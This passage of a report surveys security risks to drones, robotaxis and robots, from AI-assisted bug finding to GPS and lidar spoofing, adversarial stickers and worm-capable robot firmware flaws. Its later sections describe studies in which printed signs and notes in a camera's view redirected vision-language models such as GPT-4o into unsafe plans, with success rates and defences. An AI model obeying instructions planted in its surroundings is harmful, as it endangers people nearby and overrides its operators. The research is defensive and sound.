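In more than half of these flaws, the autopilot mishandled commands, for instance by accepting impossible values. Eight were in safeguards. In one, the drone may fly through a no-fly zone that the operator uploaded after loading the mission, because the autopilot doesn't reliably check the old mission against the new zone. The tests sent commands as an operator's ground station would, so an outsider would often need access to the control link to exploit such a flaw. Many of the flaws could also cause an accident without an attacker.

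The AI model needed researchers to select the relevant code first. In a small trial with one known flaw, it found the flaw in all three attempts when given only that code, but neither it nor three other models found the flaw when given the complete source files.

Evidence on how quickly flaws can be found comes mainly from ordinary software. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that an Anthropic AI model helped find 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser early that year, from reports submitted over two weeks. By April, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found 271 more, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

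This comparison probably overstates what the newer model contributed. TechRadar reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, partly credited software it had built around the model. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that many of the 271 were probably minor and that, by Mozilla's account, an elite human researcher could have found them all. But elite researchers are scarce, and a model can work on many programs at once.

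### The defenders' reply

Defenders can use the same tools, and Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argued that they now have a chance to win "decisively". The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that he believes defects are finite and defenders can find them all. This is plausible for a program that rarely changes, but a robotaxi company keeps adding code for new cities and situations, and some of that code will have new flaws.

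Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May report on its programme for defenders, claims that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. It says progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. As part of this work, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source projects by 22 May, and the projects had patched 97 of them, about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

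Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches, according to a passage from its report quoted on longform.social. The figure is low partly because many of the disclosures were only weeks old. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) also found something "fishy" about the data and criticised the company for withholding details.

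### Who gains when a fleet is slow to patch?

Suppose an attacker and a defender search for the same flaw with equally good tools, and each needs m days on average to find it. After finding it, the defender needs another D days to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine. If the two searches are independent and equally likely to succeed on any day, the chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the fix is in place is

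1 − ½ · e^(−D/m)

| Average search time, m | Time to fix the fleet, D | Chance that the attacker gets there in time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 30 days | 57% |
| 20 days | 30 days | 89% |
| 20 days | 2 days | 55% |

Making both searches ten times faster helps the attacker if the fix still takes 30 days. To restore roughly the original odds, the defender has to make the fix about ten times faster too.

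The result changes if the defender searches for 60 days before releasing the software. The defender then finds the flaw in 26% of cases with the slow tools and 95% with the fast ones, and the attacker's overall chance falls from about 42% with the slow tools to about 4% with the fast ones. On these assumptions, better tools favour the defender for new software and the attacker for software already on machines that are slow to patch.

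Publishing a fix can increase the risk to fleets that are slow to install it, because an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. A company that runs its own cars can update all of them quickly. Drones that run open-source autopilots are more exposed because they belong to many different owners, some of whom may never update.

A large fleet is also a more attractive target. An attack that costs $50,000 to develop and earns $100 from each machine loses money against 100 machines but nets $450,000 against 5,000. If the flaw is wormable, like the one researchers found in Unitree's robots, the attacker doesn't have to reach each machine separately. The defender can also spread the cost of designing a fix over the whole fleet, so size alone favours neither side, but it helps the attacker when the fix arrives late.

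It is reasonable to patch robots more slowly than browsers, because a faulty browser update may crash a program, while a faulty robot update may change how thousands of machines move. The conflicting fixes that Jung and colleagues wrote show how easily that can happen. An operator that needs more time can keep its machines away from the conditions where the flaw matters, as Waymo did when it restricted driving in heavy rain. This protects passengers, but it lets an opponent succeed if their only aim was to stop the service.

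## How can the surroundings be used to deceive a machine's sensors?

Robotaxis and drones act on what their sensors pick up, and an opponent can change that with a radio transmitter, a laser or a printed sign. This can make a machine go wrong even if its code has no flaw. A software patch may not help, because the software may be handling the false input as its designers intended.

### From signal to movement

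A delivery robot crossing a road collects radio signals, laser reflections and camera images many times a second. Each time, its software uses them to estimate the robot's position and recognise the objects around it, then plans a path and sends commands to the motors.

Deceptive signals enter through the sensors, but they can corrupt different steps of the machine's processing. A false satellite signal corrupts the position estimate. False laser reflections can make the machine detect an obstacle that isn't there or miss one that is. A sticker can make the software miss a stop sign. In some newer robots, a written instruction in the surroundings can change the robot's plan even when the software has recognised every object correctly.

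Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that each step feeds directly into the next with little or no human oversight, so an early error can grow, though many errors disappear in later steps. *SoK* (2025) traces how attacks on sensors lead to crashes and lists the conditions each attack needs. For example, hiding an obstacle can cause a collision only if the false signal persists while the vehicle is close and the vehicle gives its laser sensor more weight than its other sensors. A test on a complete vehicle is therefore better evidence than a test on a recognition model alone.

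### Why satellite navigation is easy to disrupt

A GPS or other satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and calculates its position from the differences. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that arrives even one microsecond late makes its satellite seem 300 metres further away.

Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals with noise so that a receiver can't calculate its position, while spoofing imitates them so that it calculates a false one. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) compares the signals' power to that of a couple of light bulbs, and they travel more than 20,000 kilometres to reach the ground.

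A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. A transmitter 2 kilometres from a drone is 10,000 times closer than a satellite. Even with a hundredth of the satellite's power, its signal would arrive about a million times stronger if no hills or buildings stood in the way. Most civilian signals also carry no proof of who sent them. Their format is public so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets an opponent imitate them.

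One transmitter can affect every receiver in range, which makes jamming a common-cause failure. If the fifty drones over the burnt forest all navigate by satellite, jamming makes them lose their positions at the same time, so spare drones don't help. When a single antenna sends spoofed signals, every receiver picks up the same signals with the same time differences between them, so all fifty drones calculate roughly the same position, wherever they really are.

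### How common is interference?

The best figures come from aviation, although the military transmitters responsible usually target drones and missiles and affect airliners by accident. Hunt quotes an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day from Benoit Figuet, who tracks them at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024. A separate working group estimated that 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month.

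The Baltic region is among the worst affected. According to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*, governments there told ICAO that interference affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected 27.4% of flights in the region.

These counts are hard to reconcile. The Baltic figure alone comes to more than 1,000 flights a day, above Figuet's estimate, while ICAO's comes to only about 57 events a day. One event can affect many flights, and a brief loss of signal may appear in one count but not in another. The figures show that interference is routine in some regions, but comparing them is a poor way to judge the trend.

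Finland received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), which cites CNN. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 50% higher than the 2025 total. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) said in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that the Federal Aviation Administration needed to do more to prevent spoofing and jamming.

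A false GPS position can cause errors throughout an aircraft, because clocks, weather radar and other equipment also rely on GPS. Hunt describes ground-proximity systems that warn pilots to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe height. A pilots' federation worries that crews will stop trusting these warnings. Pilots can at least silence the alarm and navigate with ground-based transmitters. A small drone has no pilot on board and usually carries much less backup equipment.

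### Authenticated signals and inertial navigation

A satellite can prove where its messages come from by adding a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Europe's Galileo satellites do this on their open civilian signal. A receiver that checks the code can reject an ordinary forgery, but the code does not protect it against jamming.

Authentication also gives limited protection against relayed signals. An opponent can record genuine signals and retransmit them slightly later. The code is still valid, but the receiver calculates its position from the arrival times, which are now wrong. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, describes the same weakness in keyless cars. Researchers unlocked a car and drove it away by relaying radio messages between it and a key several hundred metres away, without breaking any encryption.

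Hamad and colleagues therefore want sensors to check the physical signal as well as the data it carries. A keyless car can measure how long a message takes to reach the key and return, which shows whether the key is too far away, but a satellite receiver can't do this because it only receives signals.

Inertial navigation avoids radio signals altogether. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the machine's own movements, and software adds these up from the last known position. Nobody can jam this from a distance with an ordinary radio transmitter, but small measurement errors also add up. If an accelerometer has a constant error of b metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is

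½ · b · t²

If the measured acceleration is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the estimated position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. More expensive instruments drift much less. On a cheap drone, inertial navigation can cover a short outage or a return to open ground, but not a long flight.

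A machine can also compare its satellite position with the position estimated from its inertial sensors, and raise an alarm if they differ too much. It has to tolerate at least the normal drift to avoid constant false alarms, so small or gradual deceptions can go undetected. In swarm simulations by Yao and colleagues, a false shift of up to 10 metres in one drone's position was enough to make another drone crash.

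Machines in a group can also check their positions against each other. If two drones report the same position but their cameras or short-range radios show that they are 50 metres apart, something is probably wrong with the satellite signals. An opponent with several transmitters could make the false positions more convincing, and the check fails if a drone sends false reports to its neighbours.

Stronger signals would help as well. TRT World reports that the European Union plans to deploy satellites in low orbit to counter jamming. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up is 20 times closer than one at 20,000 kilometres, so if both transmit at the same power, its signal arrives 400 times stronger. The signal from the transmitter in the earlier example would still be about 2,500 times stronger than the satellite's, but the transmitter would have to come closer or use more power to have the same effect.

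### False laser reflections

Many automated vehicles carry lidar, a sensor that fires rapid laser pulses and times their reflections. If a reflection returns after 200 nanoseconds, the pulse has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a false pulse arrives through the same physical channel as a genuine one, so the sensor accepts it. An attacker can use false pulses to create a false obstacle or to overwrite the reflections from a real one.

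*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes several early attempts to deceive the perception software in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, by sending it false laser signals. None made the software report an obstacle, apparently because a real car produces many more points over a much wider angle than the false signals did.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe the most realistic test so far in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They placed a laser device beside a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres outside the lane for safety. The device could follow the lidar from 110 metres away.

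At 60 km/h, the device hid the pedestrian from the recognition software in at least 96% of the measurements taken between 70 and 20 metres from the pedestrian. The car needs about 20 metres to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time, so a vehicle that relied on this lidar alone would have detected the pedestrian too late. However, Sato and colleagues made only four runs at each speed, and the software they tested had no control over the car.

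The tests also included a lidar that varies its pulses to recognise its own reflections, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, a modified attack hid the pedestrian completely until the car was 50 metres away, and in 87% to 100% of measurements between 50 and 30 metres. Between 30 and 20 metres, the success rate fell to 50%. But even without an attack, the software detected the pedestrian only about half the time between 40 and 20 metres, so these results give little evidence of what the attack added at close range.

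Sato and colleagues tested a complete self-driving vehicle, a small development model running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without interference, it stopped seven metres before an inflatable car. When the laser hid the inflatable car, the vehicle drove into it. In another test, false reflections simulated a wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it for as long as the attack continued.

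These tests took place at night on a private road, at only 5 km/h for the crash and 15 km/h for the false wall. The vehicle used an older type of lidar and detected obstacles from lidar data alone. The high-speed test showed that the laser can hide a person from a fast car's sensor, and the slow test showed that hiding an object can cause a crash, but none of these experiments attacked a self-driving vehicle at high speed.

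False reflections can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many automated vehicles locate themselves by matching lidar scans to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that false reflections shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in tests on real ground vehicles. The attack worked against three popular methods of matching scans.

### Comparing one sensor with another

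Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which makes it much harder for an attacker to create a false object in a chosen place. Pulse fingerprinting also makes attacks more difficult. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and Sato and colleagues urge them to strengthen the features for security. But more complicated fingerprints need more laser pulses, and the extra light could harm people's eyes.

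Defences that focus on lasers may also miss other kinds of attack. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference instead of laser light to change a lidar's output.

A vehicle can check its lidar against its cameras and radar, and slow down if the camera shows a pedestrian where the lidar shows an empty road. But this helps only if the software gives the camera enough weight, and it doesn't expose every contradiction. A single camera measures direction much better than distance. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that exploits this by placing false lidar points behind a real car, in the same direction from the camera. Both sensors then appear to agree that a car is there, but the software may calculate the wrong distance. Physical experiments showed that the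 attacker's laser could place such points steadily, though not yet with both the laser device and the target moving.

Another check is to compare lidar scans from neighbouring vehicles, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) do in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. An attacker's laser usually has to aim at one lidar at a time, so a false wall appears in one vehicle's scan but not in its neighbours'. The method identified each type of attack in simulation. It depends on honest reports from a neighbour that can see the same place, and a lone robotaxi at night may not have one.

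Spreading sensing across several machines helps against lidar deception but much less against satellite jamming. If a laser is aimed at one car, the others can still reveal that its readings are false, whereas a jammer can block satellite signals to every receiver in range.

Sato and colleagues also recommend watching for signs of the attack itself. Their hiding method leaves an unusual, random pattern of points, which software should be able to detect. Detecting the pattern would show that the lidar is unreliable, but not what is in front of the vehicle. They suggest that the vehicle slow down in that case, as human drivers should when they are unsure.

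### Altered traffic signs

Cameras are easier to deceive than lidar because an attacker needs only a printer. Researchers have designed stickers that stop recognition software from detecting a traffic sign that a person would still recognise. They adjust the pattern repeatedly until the software fails. They often do this on a model they can run themselves, and hope that the pattern also works on other models.

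Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such stickers on four recent car models from major brands. They drove each car at 5 mph towards stop signs or 25 mph signs in a rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres away. They combined three published attack methods with two recognition models, giving 30 different tests across the cars and signs, and ran each test three times.

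In 28 of the 30 tests, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both used the same model of car, the stickers hid a stop sign in all three runs. The stickers' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when researchers tried their stickers on unfamiliar software.

Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even if the sign had been visible for only one second. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the sticker works with probability p at each of n moments, and the moments are independent, it hides the sign throughout with probability

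pⁿ

With p at 0.9 and n at 10, this is only about 35%. Creating a false sign is easier because the car has to detect it only once, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With n still at 10, even a poor imitation with a 10% chance of fooling the car at each moment succeeds in about 65% of approaches.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because the one car without it resisted all six tests and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' recognition software probably matter too.

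The experiment has other limits. The cars drove slowly in bright sunshine, and the systems mainly displayed signs to a human driver. A robotaxi may also have a map that includes the stop sign. This protects it against a sticker on a permanent sign but not against a fake temporary sign, because roadworks signs appear where the map is out of date.

Adversarial training is one defence for recognition software. Engineers create altered images that fool the model, label them correctly and train the model on them, which makes it harder to fool with similar alterations. But they can't include every pattern an opponent might invent, and training against one kind of sticker doesn't guarantee protection against another. Adversarial training also does little against a false sign that is legible.

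### When a robot follows written instructions

Some newer robots use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The text may be a plan, such as "stop" or "pick up the banana", which other software turns into movement. These models can help robots handle situations the designers did not foresee, partly because they can interpret signs. But this also lets a stranger give a robot instructions by writing them where its camera can see them.

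Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a printed sign could deceive a small robot car. They parked another robot car directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. They then placed a sign with an instruction to go ahead on or near the parked car.

OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the wrong command for 87.8% of the camera images when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it stood to one side, compared with 4.3% when there was no sign. The open model InternVL was wrong for 54.3% and 42.1% of the images with the sign in those positions, and 17.4% without it. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the danger of a collision but still treated the sign as evidence that going forward was safe.

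Burbano and colleagues used a systematic search to choose the wording and appearance of their signs. They scored commands for individual images, not collisions. They tested continuous movement only in simulation, where a drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

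Printed notes can also mislead a machine. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets beneath a robot arm. They placed one of 20 misleading notes on the table and asked three models to plan where the arm should put a piece of fruit. The arm never moved, so the results cover only the plans.

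Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked on GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Both models were easier to mislead when the command was more detailed. When the command spelled out the sorting rule, a note could replace that rule with another.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences. The table below gives the share of trials in which a note misdirected the plan.

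| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model to check the plan in a separate step | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model receives the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen's explanations usually left the note out, so its low figure may not reflect better judgement, and a more noticeable note might work better against it. In nearly all the successful attacks on all three models, the explanation mentioned the note, which suggests that the models detected the text but gave it too much authority. Newer models are now available, and the percentages may not apply to them.

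Covering the text works perfectly in this experiment because the task requires no reading. But a robot that sorts medicines or finds a warehouse shelf needs to read labels, and a robotaxi needs to obey signs that road workers hold up. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker could accept commands only from members of its household, but a machine on a public street has no fixed list of people to obey. It would also be dangerous for a robotaxi to reject traffic directions from strangers, because it might ignore a real police officer.

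Instructions can also arrive as speech, web pages or messages from other software, according to *AuthGuard-R* (2026). It describes attacks that keep a robot stopped or distracted with false but plausible warnings. These are especially hard to filter because the robot should still take real warnings seriously. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task. A separate safety check could stop the robot from driving into an obstacle regardless of any sign, but it couldn't easily tell whether a detour sign is genuine. Burbano and colleagues did not test whether adversarial training would help.

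### Do laboratory attacks matter on real roads?

Airlines encounter interference with satellite navigation every day, so that threat is no longer in doubt. The threat to lidar and cameras is still disputed, and the evidence for it comes from staged tests.

Sceptics can point out that 28 sticker tests failed, that a commercial robotaxi combines several sensors with a map, and that an opponent could cause a crash more cheaply, for example by throwing rocks. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe industry practice against GPS and lidar attacks as "relatively mature" and consider camera-based software the newer concern.

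Sato and colleagues consider high-speed crashes very likely to be feasible and see no major technical obstacle to using their device on public roads, though they admit it is expensive. They argue that an attack on the sensors could damage trust in the technology in a way that a thrown rock would not, and that combining sensors is still far from a sufficient defence. They informed several companies before publishing and acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. Outsiders can't tell how well those countermeasures work without results from the companies' vehicles.

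The 6.7% average also understates the risk that stickers pose to a fleet, because an opponent can rent a car, try all the stickers and use only the ones that work. Two stickers worked every time on one model, and other cars of that model with the same software would probably miss the sign too. Robotaxis are harder to study because nobody outside the company can take one to an empty car park and test it repeatedly.

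Whether an attack matters also depends on its aim. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker must deceive the vehicle continuously until it is too late to brake. A false obstacle may need to fool the vehicle for only a few moments, because it brakes as soon as it detects one. Operators should therefore expect attacks that make vehicles brake or stop needlessly before attacks that make them hit something. Having a fleet helps somewhat, because when several cars brake for nothing at the same place, operators have reason to inspect it and route other cars around it.

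## Can one compromised machine or account expose the whole fleet?

A misleading sign or a laser affects only the machines that come near it. An attacker who gets into one machine's software may be able to affect many more, because the rest of the fleet usually runs the same program, may hold the same secret keys and often takes orders from the same server.

### Why robots are easy to study

Strangers can get much closer to a delivery robot than to a bank's servers, which sit behind locked doors. The robot passes people all day, close enough for a phone in someone's pocket to exchange radio messages with it. A thief can put one in a van, and buying one is even simpler. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and another security researcher shared the cost of a Go2, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, and worked on it for seven days. They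 found two ways to take full control of it through the same component, one in an older version of its firmware (the software built into a device) and one in a newer version.

Price and availability affect which robots security researchers examine. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, finds large differences between makers and criticises Unitree for serious flaws that affect its entire fleet. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, says researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Part of the difference between makers may therefore reflect how closely researchers have examined their robots. Waymo doesn't sell its robotaxis, which slows outside researchers looking for flaws but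 doesn't show that the software has fewer of them.

What a researcher learns from one robot often applies to others that look very different. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, with two main branches, one for humanoids and one for four-legged robots.

### A Bluetooth flaw in four models

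New owners connect Unitree's robots to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in this setup process that let anyone within range take full control of the robot. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of Texas hackers, credits the discovery to Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov.

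Several ordinary mistakes combined. The robots accepted only encrypted setup messages, but every robot used the same key, and Makris had already published it in July. The check for an authorised user relied on that key too, so anyone who had it could pass. The robot then handed the Wi-Fi details to its operating system without checking them, which let an attacker insert commands. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots as a means of attack, concludes that the encryption provided no effective secrecy because the whole fleet shared one key.

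The people who found the flaw called it wormable because an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over in the same way. AHA! describes an attacker who captures one robot and walks it towards others to infect them, which isn't possible with a desktop computer.

Unitree responded slowly. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, and according to AHA!'s timeline, it indicated in July that a fix might take years. Unitree stopped replying that month. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

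INCIBE's record, last revised in January 2026, lists the flaw in G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 and Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8. Those are the newest versions AHA! reported testing, so later versions may also have the flaw.

### Two more routes into a humanoid

On 27 August 2026 Laflamme published two further ways to take control of the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid sold as a separate model. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that the robot costs about $20,000 and that Laflamme studied it for about three months. He reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

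The first route starts on the robot's local network. The robot's chatbot barely checked where it stored uploaded files, so an attacker could place a program where another service would run it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) records that the attack required no login. The attacker would then control the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speakers.

The second route starts over Bluetooth, and this time each robot had its own key. The robot sent that key to any nearby device that requested it, encrypted so that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service decrypted it for anyone logged in to a free Unitree account, not just the robot's owner. With the key, Laflamme could use further flaws in the Wi-Fi setup to take full control of the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists all G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

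Laflamme warned that an attacker could disable the collision detection of a machine that weighs about 90 pounds. He also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but tested this with only two robots in one room.

Unitree handled this report much better. Paganini writes that the company added the missing ownership check within about two months and paid $5,000 for the two discoveries, and that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. Because the check runs on Unitree's servers, it protected every robot at once without owners having to do anything, and it blocked the attack in the form Laflamme had demonstrated.

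The fix left the flaws inside the robots in place, but an attacker now needed either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The Hacker News pointed out the day after the disclosure that an owner could still recover the key to their own robot. A seller might therefore keep a working key, unless the maker replaces keys when a robot changes owners.

At the end of August, nobody had confirmed which firmware version fixed these flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). In Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked the fix himself. The number of owners who have installed it is unknown.

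### Has a robot worm spread outside a laboratory?

No published report appears to document the compromise of a whole fleet. AHA! classed exploitation of the 2025 flaw as proof of concept, meaning researchers had shown it could work. The only known spread using the 2026 flaws is from one of Laflamme's robots to the other.

Some security companies have made stronger claims. Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* has a headline suggesting that criminals are already attacking the G1 EDU, and its summary mentions exploitation "in the wild". The alert later attributes all known exploitation to researchers and adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had not included the flaws in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

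The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a robot that secretly records its surroundings can otherwise work normally, so its owner may never report anything. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* (2025) reasonably argues that spread in practice would depend on how owners configure, patch and use their robots.

### How fast would a worm spread?

Suppose an infected robot comes within radio range of c new robots a day, infects each with probability p, and keeps doing so for D days until somebody repairs or isolates it. On average it infects

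R = c · p · D

other robots. If R is above 1, each infected robot more than replaces itself and the outbreak tends to grow. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

If each meeting has a 0.5 chance of passing on the worm (p) and a robot stays infectious for 10 days (D), a robot that meets two others a day infects 10 on average. Each infected robot causes one new infection a day, so the number of infected robots doubles daily and passes 1,000 on the tenth day, provided enough uninfected robots remain. A robot that meets only one other every ten days infects an average of 0.5. Counting the first robot, that outbreak infects an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two robots.

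With these values of p and D, the threshold is one new contact every five days. Laflamme's test shows that p can be above zero but provides no information about c, which depends on where people use the robots.

If only a share s of the robots have the flaw, R becomes s · c · p · D. In the table, p stays at 0.5 and the other values change. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | New contacts per day | Share with the flaw | Days until repair | New infections per robot |
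|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots meet often | 2 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Robots rarely meet | 0.1 | 100% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Robots rarely meet, and repairs are slow | 0.1 | 100% | 60 | 3 |
| Robots meet often, but half run different software | 2 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Robots meet often, but 95% already have the patch | 2 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Robots meet often, but staff isolate infected ones in 12 hours | 2 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

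Mobility mainly changes how often an infected robot encounters new machines. If ten robots never leave one laboratory, a worm may infect all of them within a day, but it can then spread further only if someone takes a robot elsewhere, for example to a trade fair or a repair shop. Delivery robots encounter new machines every day as part of their work.

Movement also shortens each contact between machines. Two delivery robots with a radio range of 10 metres, passing in opposite directions at 1.5 metres per second each, are in contact for about seven seconds. An attack that takes a minute will fail on the street but succeed at the charging station, where robots stand side by side for hours. An operator can reduce that risk considerably by turning off the setup radio on robots already in service.

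A more uniform fleet has a larger s, the fraction of robots that are vulnerable. Running different software on half the robots halves R, the average number of robots that each compromised robot infects. If R starts at 10, it falls only to 5, and the outbreak still spreads fast. Bringing R below 1 would require more than 90% of the robots to be immune. Using different models doesn't help if they share the vulnerable part, as the Go2 and G1 did in 2025.

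Slow repair can make an outbreak grow when it would otherwise have died out, as the third row of the table shows. Patching may also fail on robots that are already infected. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could plant software that runs when the robot starts up and blocks new firmware without the owner noticing. Patching would then protect the healthy robots and lower s, but an infected robot would remain infectious until somebody repaired it by hand.

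Patches often fail to reach the machines that need them. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) cites the WannaCry ransomware attacks on ordinary computers, which exploited a flaw that many users had not patched even though a patch existed. Hamad and Steinhorst expect the problem to be worse for autonomous machines, because a single car can contain 70 to 100 electronic control units with software from many companies, and because many cheap devices can't receive updates by radio.

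Sometimes there is no known patch to install. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of published flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it includes 255 flaws specific to robots, and attackers could use 167 of them over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group confirmed fixes for only 127 of the 255, or about 50%, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Makers may have fixed some of the others without announcing it.

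### When one server controls every machine

A worm needs robots to meet. An attacker who goes through a central service doesn't, because every machine is already connected to it.

An early warning came in July 2015, when the journalist Andy Greenberg described in Wired how Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while he was driving it on a motorway. They reached the car through its entertainment system, which had a mobile data connection. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners new software on USB sticks. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the route inside its network, which protected cars whose owners never installed the software.

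Ten years later, gaining access to a fleet of robot vacuum cleaners took much less skill. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo with a game controller. According to DroneXL (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum's app communicated with DJI's servers, and wrote his own program to do the same. About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries then responded to him as if he were their operator. He could have looked through their cameras, listened through their microphones and viewed floor plans of strangers' homes.

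Azdoufal had logged in with the digital token for his own vacuum. The server confirmed that the token was genuine (authentication) but did not limit his access to that vacuum (authorisation). DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI says it has fixed the flaw and has promised him $30,000.

Other makers, including Unitree with its key service, have made nearly the same mistake. Robots from the Chinese company Pudu carry food in restaurants and supplies in hospitals. Red Hot Cyber reports that Pudu's system made no further checks after the first login, so an attacker could send robots to new places or disable a restaurant's whole fleet. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker, who found the flaw, writes that Pudu ignored several emails, then replied within 48 hours of a warning to its customers,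 including a company with more than 7,000 restaurants in Japan. This is one side's account, but it suggests that large customers can speed up a repair more than a lone researcher can.

Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who came across a public web interface could, without logging in, see where Unitree's older Go1 robot dogs were and watch live video from those that were online. Attackers could also take full control of any robot that still had its default password.

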